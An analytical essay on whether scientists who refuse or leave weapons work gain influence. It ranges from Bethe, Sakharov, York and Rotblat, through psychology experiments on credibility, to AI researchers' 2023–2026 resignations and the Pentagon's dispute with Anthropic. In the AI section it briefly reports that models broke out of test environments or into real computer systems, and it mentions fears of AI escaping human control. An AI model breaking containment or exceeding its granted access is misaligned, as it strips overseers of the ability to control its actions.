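Bethe was 88 when he issued the appeal that Rotblat quoted in 1995. He wrote that scientists could still influence governments "by withholding their skills". He had withheld his own in 1950, for less than a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995) lists other veterans who endorsed the appeal, including York, Glenn Seaborg and Rotblat's old group leader, Robert Wilson.

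The federation's president, Jeremy Stone, released the appeal on 25 July at a Pugwash conference in Hiroshima. Pugwash had never issued one like it, although a senior Pugwash official said it had considered doing so. Appealing to governments is easier than appealing to colleagues, because it doesn't imply that anyone present is doing something wrong. Even so, all but one of the Pugwash Council members at the conference endorsed Bethe's letter, and so did the Council as a body.

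At the same conference, Rotblat gave a lecture on America's guilt in dropping the bomb. "Their use was unjustified. Their making was unnecessary," he said, and he apologised to the Japanese people. Stone stood up and criticised him for scheduling no other view. Another participant said afterwards that the lecture was "too simple, and at least partly wrong". Rotblat, who had left the bomb project, and Bethe, who had stayed, were asking for different things, so the responses to them are not directly comparable. Rotblat was making a disputed claim about 1945. Bethe, who believed that the bombing had saved Japanese lives, asked his colleagues only to stop further work, so they could agree with him without condemning what they had done in the war. The account of the lecture also comes from Stone's own organisation.

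It isn't clear that any weapons scientist resigned because of the appeal. Bethe followed it in April 1997 with a letter asking President Clinton to rule out research on new nuclear weapons (Disarmament Diplomacy, *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons*, 1997). *Nuclear Specter Haunts Us Still*, a Los Angeles Times article on his campaign, mentioned both his Nobel Prize and his post at Los Alamos but misidentified his university.

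### Sakharov inside the Installation

In August 1948 Sakharov thought of the "layer cake", the arrangement of fuel that made the first Soviet hydrogen bomb possible. Two years later he moved to the secret weapons laboratory at Sarov. In his memoirs, quoted in Physics Today, he wrote that he had "no doubts as to the vital importance of creating a Soviet superweapon". Refusing would also have been far more dangerous for him than for Bethe. Stone (1994) writes that among Soviet atomic scientists only Pyotr Kapitsa could opt out of bomb work without dire consequences, and even he spent seven years under house arrest.

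Sakharov began to have doubts because of a propaganda article that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb project, asked him to write in 1957. The article was to argue against the American "clean bomb", which was supposed to leave little radioactive debris. But the neutrons from any hydrogen bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon, which lasts for thousands of years. Sakharov assumed that even the smallest dose of radiation can do harm, so tiny doses to very many people would add up to a definite number of deaths. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, he estimated that each megaton of a clean bomb would kill 6,600 people over the next 8,000 years.

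After Khrushchev announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1958, Sakharov looked for ways to make testing unnecessary. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023) reproduces a page of his memoirs that lists his proposals. He wanted designers to rework the bombs awaiting tests so that the military could accept them untested. He also wanted money for computers and for experiments to imitate parts of an explosion. Only someone inside the programme could have made these suggestions, because nobody else knew what the designers were waiting to test.

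In July 1961 Khrushchev told a Kremlin meeting that he would resume nuclear testing. Only Sakharov objected openly. Khrushchev answered that the tests would show the Americans they could not intimidate the Soviet Union (von Hippel, 2017). Sakharov then helped prepare the tests, including the 50-megaton bomb exploded that October, the most powerful ever. By his own figure, the radioactive carbon from that explosion would eventually kill about 330,000 people.

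The next year he tried to prevent a test he considered technically pointless. When he failed, he put his face down on his desk and wept. He called it the most terrible lesson of his life: "you can't sit on two chairs." But he stayed at the Installation for almost six more years.

The best argument for Sakharov's staying in weapons work is the 1963 test ban treaty. According to the admiring website sakharov.space, the breakthrough became possible only after he convinced Khrushchev to ban the most dangerous tests and leave underground ones aside. But the idea was not his, and the Soviet Union had already refused a proposal to ban atmospheric tests first before March 1960, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In a United Nations record of the Geneva disarmament talks, a Western delegate offers to sign a partial ban if the two sides cannot agree on a complete one. Other Soviet weapons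 scientists also pressed for a partial ban. Adamskii, who worked at the same laboratory as Sakharov, described how he and several colleagues tried to win over Soviet policy-makers.

Sakharov's part was probably to revive an idea that Moscow had rejected, at a time when the Cuban Missile Crisis had made Khrushchev more willing to listen. That would be a real contribution, though smaller than his admirers claim. Sakharov was proud of it and thought the treaty had saved hundreds of thousands of lives or more. He concluded that his presence at the Installation might be decisive in some future crisis. His later years there seem to have produced nothing comparable.

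### Sakharov after his exclusion

By 1966 Sakharov was taking part in public campaigns against political repression while still doing military work. At the beginning of 1968 he started an essay on nuclear war, famine and freedom of thought. He wrote it at the Installation between seven in the evening and midnight, he recalled in *Sakharov*, the memoir extracts that *Time* published. Copies soon circulated illegally. In June the laboratory's scientific director, Yuli Khariton, told him that the head of the KGB wanted him to withdraw the essay. Khariton read it overnight and said it was awful. A Dutch newspaper published it on 6 July, and by mid-July Sakharov had left his office for the last time.

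Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge of nuclear weapons, summoned Sakharov and said that he had enjoyed the privileges he now criticised and had himself helped to break the American atomic monopoly. "You have no moral right to judge our generation," Slavsky told him. Building weapons can therefore weaken a critic's moral authority as well as strengthen it, because the people he criticises can call him a hypocrite. A couple of weeks later, Khariton passed on Slavsky's order that Sakharov stay in Moscow, which Sakharov considered "tantamount to being fired". He also lost his security clearance, according to CEPA.

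Sakharov lost all his access just as he gained an enormous audience. Publishers printed more than 18 million copies of his essay worldwide in 1968 and 1969. A contributor to Physics Today's *Special Issue* (1990) remembered that most physicists had never heard of him until then, because the state had kept his work secret. His record as a weapon builder therefore didn't help his public reputation until he was already leaving weapons work. Afterwards journalists almost always called him the father of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, which must have made people curious to read him. Sakharov thought that liberals abroad were glad to hear a kindred voice from behind the Iron Curtain, while conservatives liked his criticism of Soviet society.

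Sakharov won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975 for opposing the abuse of power and for his work on human rights, according to the Nobel Prize Museum's *Sakharov under surveillance*. The Soviet government would not let him travel to Oslo. In 1980 it banished him to the closed city of Gorky, where he spent almost seven years.

In February 1987, two months after his release, Sakharov spoke at a forum in Moscow against the Soviet government's refusal to agree to large missile cuts unless the United States limited its Strategic Defense Initiative. In *Of Arms and Reforms*, the text of his speeches, he called the American system "a kind of 'Maginot line in space'", expensive and easy to defeat with decoys or extra warheads. He argued that the Soviet Union should drop its condition because the cuts would be safe even if America built the system. Two prominent Soviet scholars argued against him at length,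 and *Pravda* left his main point out of its report.

Soon afterwards the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles. *Time*'s editors noted that this came close to Sakharov's position, though Sakharov also wanted long-range missiles handled separately. The timing alone does not prove that Gorbachev was following Sakharov's advice. If he was, Sakharov influenced policy almost nineteen years after losing his clearance. Sakharov admitted that he was relying on published sources and might not know all the details.

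### Herbert York

York enriched uranium for the Manhattan Project and in 1952 became the first director of Livermore. After Sputnik he joined Eisenhower's science advisers and then moved to the Pentagon. The US Department of Energy's *Herbert F. York, 2000* records that he was the first Director of Defense Research and Engineering, responsible for all military research. He returned to California early in the Kennedy administration. In 1970 he published *Race to Oblivion*, about America's dilemma "of steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Herbert York (1921-2009)*.

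York kept his access to government after publishing the book. In 1977 he became a senior consultant to the Secretary of Defense, and from 1979 to 1981 he was President Carter's chief negotiator for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Bethe had got a study started and Sakharov had revived an old proposal, but no other critic discussed here held such a powerful position in arms control. The negotiators made considerable progress, but opposition in both Washington and Moscow ended the talks without a treaty.

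A colleague who travelled with York during a later campaign for the test ban wrote on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) that the further York got from weapons work, the more he wanted to end testing altogether. He may have learned from experience, or he may have been unable to hold such a view while he was running Livermore, whose representatives opposed the ban in 1958.

### Why officials listened

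Up-to-date secret knowledge was the most valuable thing these men had. Bethe knew how well the United States could detect Soviet tests, and Sakharov knew when a test had no technical purpose. An outsider could only have guessed at such things, and could not have argued about them with a general. Such knowledge goes out of date, which is one reason Bethe kept consulting and kept his clearance.

Officials also have to believe that an adviser is on their side. Eisenhower had got to know Rabi while president of Columbia University, and Rabi brought Bethe in. Bethe had worked on the hydrogen bomb despite his misgivings, which showed that he would accept a decision he disliked. This probably reassured officials more than his opinions worried them. Rotblat's early departure from Los Alamos made officials in London trust him less.

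Experience also protected the builders from being dismissed as ignorant. According to Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces*, official institutions in both countries tended to dismiss scientists who wanted peace as "amateurs". Nobody could call Bethe an amateur, but the same was true of Teller, so their credentials did little to settle their disagreements over the cavity or the X-ray laser. Expertise did not make the scientists at Geneva impartial. The APS Forum on Physics & Society points out that the Soviet experts always rated detection methods more highly than the Americans did, which suited a government that wanted few inspectors on its soil.

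Weapons experience alone did not make officials listen, since the Franck group had it and had little success. According to McGowan, Franck had even let Germany recruit him for its poison gas programme in the First World War. The main difference between Franck in 1945 and Bethe in 1957 was that Eisenhower had asked for advice before he made up his mind.

It is hard to tell how much of these critics' influence came from having built weapons and how much came from their fame as physicists. Bethe told Weiner that he found it slightly easier to get a hearing outside his own department after he won the 1967 Nobel Prize for work on how stars produce energy.

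### The price of a seat

Bethe's admission that he conceded too much is the first argument against working from inside the government. He was honest to accept Teller's result about the cavity, but in meetings he also conceded false points to people he had to keep working with. A critic outside the government might have known less but would have had less reason to accommodate them.

Insiders can also make a programme look more respectable than they think it is. Bethe called the hydrogen bomb "a calamity" in 1954 and added that once the government had decided to build it he had "cooperated to the best of my ability". Supporters of the bomb could cite his cooperation as a strong endorsement. Sakharov did something worse by his own standards, since he used his skill to explode bombs whose death toll he had calculated.

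The government also controls what an insider may say and whether he remains one. Bethe had to submit his criticism of missile defence to the department that was building it. Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954 and Sakharov lost his in 1968, as their colleagues could see. Even so, an American scientist, unlike Sakharov, could usually argue in public and keep his access if he was useful enough and stayed within the security rules.

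The table compares Bethe, Sakharov and York with four cases from the earlier history. The last column leaves out effects reported only by an admirer.

| | Built nuclear weapons? | Abstained? | Abstention publicly known? | Access to officials | Documented policy effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethe | Yes | From the hydrogen bomb, for less than a year | Colleagues knew, and his criticism was public | High from 1956 | His study prepared the American offer of test-ban talks in 1958 |
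| Sakharov | Yes | No; excluded in 1968 | Does not apply | High until 1968, then almost none | Probably a share in Soviet acceptance of the 1963 treaty |
| York | Yes | No | Does not apply | Very high, with gaps | None; the talks he led failed |
| Rotblat | Worked on the bomb until late 1944 | Left | Not widely until 1985 | Mainly through Pugwash | None from leaving; Pugwash's share in the treaties is disputed |
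| Meitner | No | Refused in 1943 | Hardly at all in her lifetime | Slight | None |
| Franck group | Yes | No | Does not apply | Formal but ineffective in 1945 | None on the use of the bomb |
| Göttingen physicists | No, though some had worked on Germany's wartime uranium project | Refused in advance in 1957 | Immediately | Five met Adenauer | None on arming the Bundeswehr |

Seven cases, two of them groups, are far too few to settle whether building or refusing gives a scientist more weight. The builders in the table also had much better opportunities to influence policy than Meitner had in Sweden. The scientists lived under different governments, so Sakharov's expulsion is weak evidence of what Bethe risked.

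The larger problem is how people were selected for the table. Historians write about Bethe, Sakharov and York because they became influential, but thousands of others who built nuclear weapons never influenced a treaty. Some of them must have raised doubts with superiors who ignored them. A fair count would also include Teller, who built the same weapons as Bethe and used his standing to oppose the test ban.

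## Does giving something up make an adviser more believable?

Giving up a job over a danger is good evidence that a person believes in the danger, but much weaker evidence that the danger is real. Psychology experiments fit this fairly well. Listeners trust a speaker more if he argues against his own interest or follows his own advice, but his conduct changes their opinion of him more than their opinion of what he recommends.

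The nuclear cases alone can't show whether giving something up makes an adviser more believable, because Bethe and Rotblat differed in fame, friends and nationality as well as in their records on the bomb. An experimenter can test this by describing the same speaker to two groups and changing only what he has given up.

### What a resignation reveals

A costly signal is an act that reveals a belief because people without that belief would seldom make the sacrifice it requires. Anyone can say that a weapon is a grave danger, but someone who was exaggerating, or was only mildly worried, probably wouldn't leave a good job over it.

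An invented example shows how much an audience can learn from a resignation. Suppose that half of the 1,000 scientists on a weapons project believe the danger is grave, and that 10 per cent of these believers quit, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Fifty believers and ten others then leave. An audience that knows only that a scientist works on the project should think it 50 per cent likely that he is a believer. If he quits, it should raise that estimate to 83 per cent, because fifty of the sixty who quit are believers.

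People also leave because they are ill, have quarrelled with the boss or want to go home. If such private reasons add five percentage points to both rates, 75 believers and 35 others quit, and a resignation raises the estimate to only 68 per cent. Rotblat's mixed motives therefore matter, even if he told the truth about the main one.

Staying reveals very little. With the original rates, 450 believers and 490 others stay, which lowers the estimate to about 48 per cent. Rotblat thought that most of his colleagues at Los Alamos had no moral scruples, but their staying is very weak evidence of it.

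If the audience never hears that the scientist has left, its estimate stays at 50 per cent. The estimate also stays there if he gives a reason that would apply equally to believers and others, such as worry about his wife. Before the 1980s, that was the only reason most people could have heard for Rotblat's departure.

The estimate depends on the ratio between the two rates, so even a painful sacrifice reveals nothing if believers and others make it equally often. An easy gesture can be informative if believers make it more often. Suppose that 60 per cent of believers and 30 per cent of others would sign a pledge. A signature then raises the estimate to 67 per cent, almost as much as a resignation does when people also quit for private reasons. But a missing signature lowers it to 36 per cent, far more than staying in the job does. Easy public gestures therefore put pressure on people who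 don't join in, which may be part of what Ruina disliked about the boycott of Star Wars research.

How strongly a sacrifice shows an adviser's beliefs depends on what the adviser expected to lose. David Parnas lost less than he had expected by resigning from the Star Wars panel, but he couldn't have known that beforehand, so his resignation is no weaker as evidence of what he believed.

Real audiences also have to guess how often different kinds of people leave. A disarmament campaigner may assume that hardly anyone leaves a weapons laboratory except on principle, while a security officer may think that spies leave about as often as pacifists. The same resignation will then convince the campaigner and worry the officer.

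### Sincere and mistaken

All these percentages concern only whether the scientist believes in the danger. To judge whether he is right, the audience also needs some idea of how often scientists believe in dangers that are real and how often they believe in dangers that aren't.

Suppose the audience thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger is grave. It expects 60 per cent of the scientists to believe the danger is grave if it is, and 40 per cent to believe so if it isn't. If a scientist's resignation raises the audience's estimate of the chance that he sincerely believes this from 50 to 83 per cent, its estimate of the chance that the danger is grave rises from 50 to about 57 per cent. Even if the audience knew for certain that he believed it, that estimate would rise only to 60 per cent.

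To persuade the audience further, the adviser would have to show that he is a better judge, through expert knowledge, a record of correct predictions or a good argument. Parnas's essays on software could do this, and his resignation probably helped mainly by getting people to read about them. Several resignations would count for more than one if each person had decided separately, but colleagues who leave together have usually been talking to each other.

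Many Manhattan Project physicists made sacrifices because they sincerely but wrongly feared a German bomb. They put aside their own research, and some moved their families to a closed town in the desert.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has tried to explain why costly acts impress people. *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation, and religion*, an early version of an article he published in 2009, covers practices such as ritual mutilation, animal sacrifice and martyrdom. People learn much of what they believe from others, who may be trying to manipulate them. Henrich argues that learners can protect themselves by considering what a person does as well as what he says. They should be more willing to adopt a belief from someone whose actions would make little sense if he didn't hold it. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays.

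A display of this kind may let an adviser show that he is sincere without any great sacrifice. Someone who says a well is clean and then drinks from it gives up nothing if he believes what he says, but a liar would be risking his health. Henrich's theory is about how beliefs spread, though, and false beliefs can spread this way too. Martyrs have died for religions that contradict each other, so they can't all have been right.

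### Arguing against one's own interest

Since the 1960s psychologists have tested the idea that people trust a speaker who argues against his own interest. In a study published in 1966 by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive, according to *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly. Tougher policing would likely hurt a criminal, so his listeners had no obvious selfish motive to suspect.

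In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied how listeners reason about a speaker's motives. Listeners who know what pressures a speaker is under ask whether those pressures explain what he says. A politician who praises environmental protection to a room full of environmentalists may only want their votes. If he says the same thing to factory owners, he risks losing votes, so listeners infer that he believes it. Petty, Fleming and colleagues describe this as a consistent finding in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation* (2001), and they found it again with a different set-up.

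Sixty-six students at Ohio State University took part in the first experiment. About half of them read the opening of an essay by Bill Johnston, a finalist for a scholarship that only one person could win. In one version he argued that he deserved the scholarship, and in the other he recommended a rival finalist, David Matthews. The students rated his trustworthiness from −3 to +3. He averaged 0.83 when he recommended himself and 1.86 when he recommended Matthews. That difference of about one point is sizeable, but with so few readers the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

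The other students read about a scholarship for the members of a single group. Johnston, who was black and whose parents had not attended the university, argued either for minority students or for the children of alumni. Readers were surprised when he supported the alumni's children, but they didn't trust him more. He averaged 0.87 when he went against his own group and 1.36 when he supported it, a difference that could easily be chance. In a further study of 48 people, some read about a white son of alumni who argued for minority students, and this didn't increase trust either. Petty and colleagues suggest that such a speaker can seem both unselfish and disloyal.

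A scientist who leaves a weapons project often makes a personal sacrifice and goes against his own side at the same time. Rotblat gave up interesting work and left an Allied project in the middle of a war. The experiment did not combine the two, so it can't show which would have the stronger effect on an audience.

In earlier work, Joseph Priester and Richard Petty had found that extra trust has a drawback, because people examined a message less carefully when the speaker went against his own interest. This was clearest among people who don't much enjoy thinking, since those who do examined the message either way. A speaker who went against his group had the opposite effect. In the second experiment of 2001, 288 students read an article with either strong or weak arguments, and the quality of the arguments affected their opinions more when the writer had gone against his group. The public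 may therefore overlook a bad argument from a scientist it admires for his sacrifice, but a scientist it sees as a defector will need a good one.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

The largest of these experiments concern climate researchers. For *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support*, Attari, Krantz and Weber (2019) recruited 3,646 Americans through an online panel. Each read about a leading researcher who gives a talk in which he advises the audience to fly less and save energy at home, and recommends one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. Afterwards someone asks how much energy he uses. Half the participants read that he has a modest home, a low energy bill and efficient appliances, and the other half that he has a large house and a high bill and has bought no efficient appliances.

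On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the modest researcher averaged 0.51 and the extravagant one 0.07. In a much smaller experiment with the same design, which the three had published in 2016, the averages were 0.55 and 0.00, so the newer experiment replicated the effect.

The scale probably exaggerates how much trust the extravagant researcher lost. Two of its six statements were that his behaviour was consistent with his advice and that he had good reasons for his behaviour. Half the participants had just read that his behaviour was inconsistent, so some of the difference in scores only shows that they had read the story. In principle, those two statements could account for the whole difference. But people's answers to the six statements tended to go together, so they likely also came to doubt his sincerity and authority.

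Support for the policies doesn't have this problem, and it changed much less. On a five-point scale, people who read about the modest researcher supported his recommendation by about 0.2 points more. For renewable energy, which nearly everyone already liked, the difference was 0.07 points and could have been due to chance. Attari and colleagues call the effect on policy support substantial, which seems generous. An effect this small would be expected if most people based their opinion of a carbon tax on something other than the researcher's home energy use.

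They also point out that people who found the researcher credible supported his policy far more often. Among those who read about the carbon tax, only four of the 34 who gave him the lowest credibility scores supported it, compared with 69 of the 81 who gave him the highest. But many of those 69 may have trusted him because they already liked the tax. The 0.2-point difference is better evidence, because the researcher each person read about was chosen at random.

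Every participant in the 2019 experiment learned something good or bad about the researcher's home, so the comparison can't show whether people rewarded modesty or punished hypocrisy. If audiences mainly punish hypocrisy, a physicist who never worked on the bomb and never mentions it may be just as believable as one who gave up a post over it.

A second experiment, with 1,772 people, tested whether a hypocrite could regain credibility. Some participants read that the researcher used to fly all over the world to give talks but now flew only twice a year, or not at all. Others read that he had reduced his energy use at home, a little or a lot. Reform restored most of his credibility, and partial reform worked about as well as complete reform, so people seemed to judge him by his current behavior.

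That is encouraging for weapon builders who become critics. If people judged Bethe and Sakharov the same way, the two men could ask others to stop without audiences always holding their earlier work against them. But running up a large energy bill is a milder offence than building nuclear weapons, and the minister who told Sakharov that he had no moral right to judge their generation was unforgiving.

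Most of these results are based on questionnaire answers. Attari and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Gordon Kraft-Todd and others, which found that people promoting home solar panels were far more effective if they had installed panels themselves. Neighbours may have taken this as a sign of sincerity, but they may also have found it useful to talk to someone who knew what the panels cost and whether the roof leaked.

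### When leaving puts people off

A resignation can also lower an adviser's standing. His former employer can say that he had a grudge or political motives, and an audience that accepts this will think he might have left regardless of what he believed about the danger. Joliot-Curie made it easy for Premier Bidault to allege political motives by announcing his refusal at a Communist Party congress.

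Leaving changes an adviser's interests, even if he has no grudge. While he works on a weapon, he has something to lose by criticising it. Afterwards he has a decision to justify, and perhaps a reputation as a critic to keep up, so people expect him to criticise it. If Eagly, Wood and Chaiken were right about how listeners reason, he gains most of the extra trust when he leaves, and his later warnings add less. Someone who objects from inside takes a new risk each time he speaks. That risk may have added to the credibility of the open letter to Congress that many Star Wars researchers signed, though none of the experiments described here tested repeated warnings.

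Colleagues who stayed are probably harder for a refuser to persuade than the public is. Psychologists use the term "do-gooder derogation" for people's tendency to run down someone whose principled behaviour makes their own look worse. This can happen even if the refuser accuses nobody, because his colleagues can draw the comparison themselves. The hostility Bethe met at Los Alamos in spring 1950 may have been partly resentment of this kind, though his colleagues there also disagreed with him about the Soviet Union. The project needed their help, so a refuser who wins over the public but antagonises his colleagues has probably not slowed the work.

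Credibility also includes competence, which tends to decline after a scientist leaves weapons work. By 1987 nobody could seriously doubt Sakharov's sincerity, but his years of banishment had not made him any more expert on missiles.

### Persuading a government

The people in these experiments were students and online volunteers who read a short text about a stranger and had little at stake. An official often knows the adviser, or knows someone who does. He can look at the adviser's file and ask another expert, and he may have a budget to defend. There is no good reason to assume that a heating bill or a scholarship essay would affect him the same way.

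Attari and colleagues say they don't know how long the effects last, even among the public, or whether support in a survey turns into political action. They cite 2017 research by Levine and Kline, who found that legislators respond far more to organised activists than to public opinion. If that is right, a resignation that helps start a campaign could matter more than one that makes many people think slightly better of the person who resigned.

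Officials may also have little doubt about an adviser's sincerity before he gives anything up. With the rates in the invented example, an audience that is already 95 per cent sure that a scientist means what he says becomes 99 per cent sure when he quits, a small gain compared with the loss of a career. There is no sign that anyone in Washington rejected the Franck Report because he thought the seven signatories were insincere. Truman's advisers doubted that a demonstration would end the war, and Franck and Szilard could not have resolved that doubt by giving something up.

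## What have AI researchers gained by leaving or refusing?

AI researchers who left companies over safety or ethics have gained a lot of attention but, so far, have changed policy very little. The clearest result came in 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an exit agreement and his former employer, OpenAI, dropped terms that had kept departing staff quiet. Later departures led to interviews, testimony and draft laws, but it is hard to show that any of them changed what a company builds or sells.

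The people discussed here worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at Anthropic, which makes Claude, or at Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, makes Gemini. Many researchers there fear that a future system much more capable than people could escape human control. Most of the people who left had this danger in mind, but one resigned over a contract with the Pentagon. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if its goals differ from the ones people intended, and alignment is the work of preventing this.

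### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly.

Geoffrey Hinton gave up a senior post at the end of a very successful career, a much smaller sacrifice than a young researcher would make by leaving. His audience was enormous, but he was already one of the most famous people in the field, and in 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. As with Bethe, it is hard to say how much of the attention came from his conduct and how much from his science.

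Hinton used his freedom to criticise Google. In a 2025 interview he said he was "very disappointed" that the company had gone back on its promise not to use AI for military purposes. He guessed that it was afraid of the Trump administration. In June 2026 he said that only public pressure would rein in the big AI companies.

### Kokotajlo's equity

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly once it came close to building AI as capable as people. OpenAI's exit agreement contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred departing employees from ever criticising the company. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

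In May the news site Vox published the terms, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed by them. The company promised not to take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the clause. Kokotajlo therefore lost far less than he had been prepared to lose, as did David Parnas when he resigned from the Star Wars panel. His refusal is still just as good evidence that he meant what he said.

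His refusal probably wouldn't have changed the terms on its own. A journalist had to obtain the documents, and OpenAI was already under scrutiny because other safety researchers were leaving. The change didn't affect what OpenAI built, but everyone who has left since then has had less to fear from criticising the company.

Jan Leike, one of the researchers who left that May, had co-led OpenAI's team working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team. Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic, where he could continue the same research.

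OpenAI employees who were worried about its safety practices left to found Anthropic, a company they considered more responsible, according to Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’*. No other departure has had such large consequences. Anthropic gave safety researchers somewhere else to work, but it also became a formidable competitor to OpenAI. It isn't obvious that the world is safer as a result, and in 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned because he thought the company was caught in a race.

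In June 2024 Kokotajlo and others published an open letter about the pressure on employees to keep quiet. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports their allegation that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised concerns. The thirteen signatories included current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind, though The Verge describes them as former OpenAI employees. They wanted companies to stop using non-disparagement clauses and to let employees warn the public when internal channels failed.

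California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter's signatories had wanted similar protections from the companies. They may have helped by showing legislators that the problem existed, though others also asked for such a law.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 and posted his farewell letter on X. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he had joined in August 2023 and wanted work that better reflected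 his values.

Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter drew heavily on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026). Its best-known passages do not mention any particular decision that Anthropic got wrong. Newspapers around the world reported on the letter, and some wrongly called Sharma the head of AI safety, a much bigger job than the one he had held. But a lawmaker who read the letter would not have known what to do about it, and nobody seems to have traced any change at Anthropic to it.

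Jacob Coxon was far less senior but reached a far larger audience. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned. The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reproduces his opening post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people and improves itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

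Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six before any of their shares vested. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up* reports that he told the news site Axios he had therefore left with none. This helped his credibility. People who doubt such warnings often suspect that they are advertising, since a product that might end the world must be very powerful. Coxon could answer that he would gain nothing if Anthropic's valuation rose.

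He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he feared what it would do as the pressure grew. That is a forecast, and giving up shares can't show that it is right. He did have first-hand knowledge of how his colleagues talked. He told WIRED that they called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

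Readers had only Coxon's word for this until Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and had not resigned, replied to the thread. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *(VIDEO) Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes the post, while Scripps News misreports the figure as under 10 per cent. Hubinger added that current models were not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

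Scripps News credits Hubinger's reply with drawing attention to Coxon's post, which passed 125 million views. Coxon had made the sacrifice of leaving, but if that is right, he owed part of his audience to a more senior colleague who stayed and was better placed to know what Anthropic could and couldn't do.

Events also helped Coxon. Over the summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments or into real computer systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it two days before Coxon resigned. Sharma published his letter before any of this happened.

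### Refusing the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove two restrictions from its contract because it wanted to use Claude for anything lawful. One restriction concerned lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, and the other concerned mass surveillance. Officials threatened that if Anthropic refused, they would cancel the $200 million contract and designate the company a "supply chain risk", which would stop other military contractors from using Claude.

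Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon carried out the designation. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later called the designation illegal retaliation. Within a few months the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. A senior official described these agreements as a "counterstatement" to the dispute and said the Pentagon would never again rely on one AI provider. The Pentagon found other suppliers even though it had been refused by a leading company and not a single scientist, who might be easier to replace. Anthropic did, however, keep its own model out of uses it objected to.

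Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders not to let the Pentagon use the companies' models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. It claimed that the deal protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording.

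### Turner's campaign inside Google

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about three months trying to prevent a similar deal at Google, and resigned when he failed. He told the story in an essay, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He began campaigning after learning that Google sold cloud services to the federal department whose immigration officers had shot dead two people, Renée Good and Alex Pretti, in January. He widened the campaign when the Pentagon began pressing AI companies.

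Turner thought about replaceability more explicitly than most of the nuclear scientists. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but it depended on a few stars. He therefore focused on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner planned for Dean to tell the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he could not stay if Google signed.

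About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop such a deal. In March Dean, Turner and other Google researchers signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic's case against the Pentagon. Turner used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal that would require human control over each use of force and forbid using AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. Under the proposal, a review body of seven senior staff would advise on contracts, and management would have to tell employees in a yearly report if it overruled that body.

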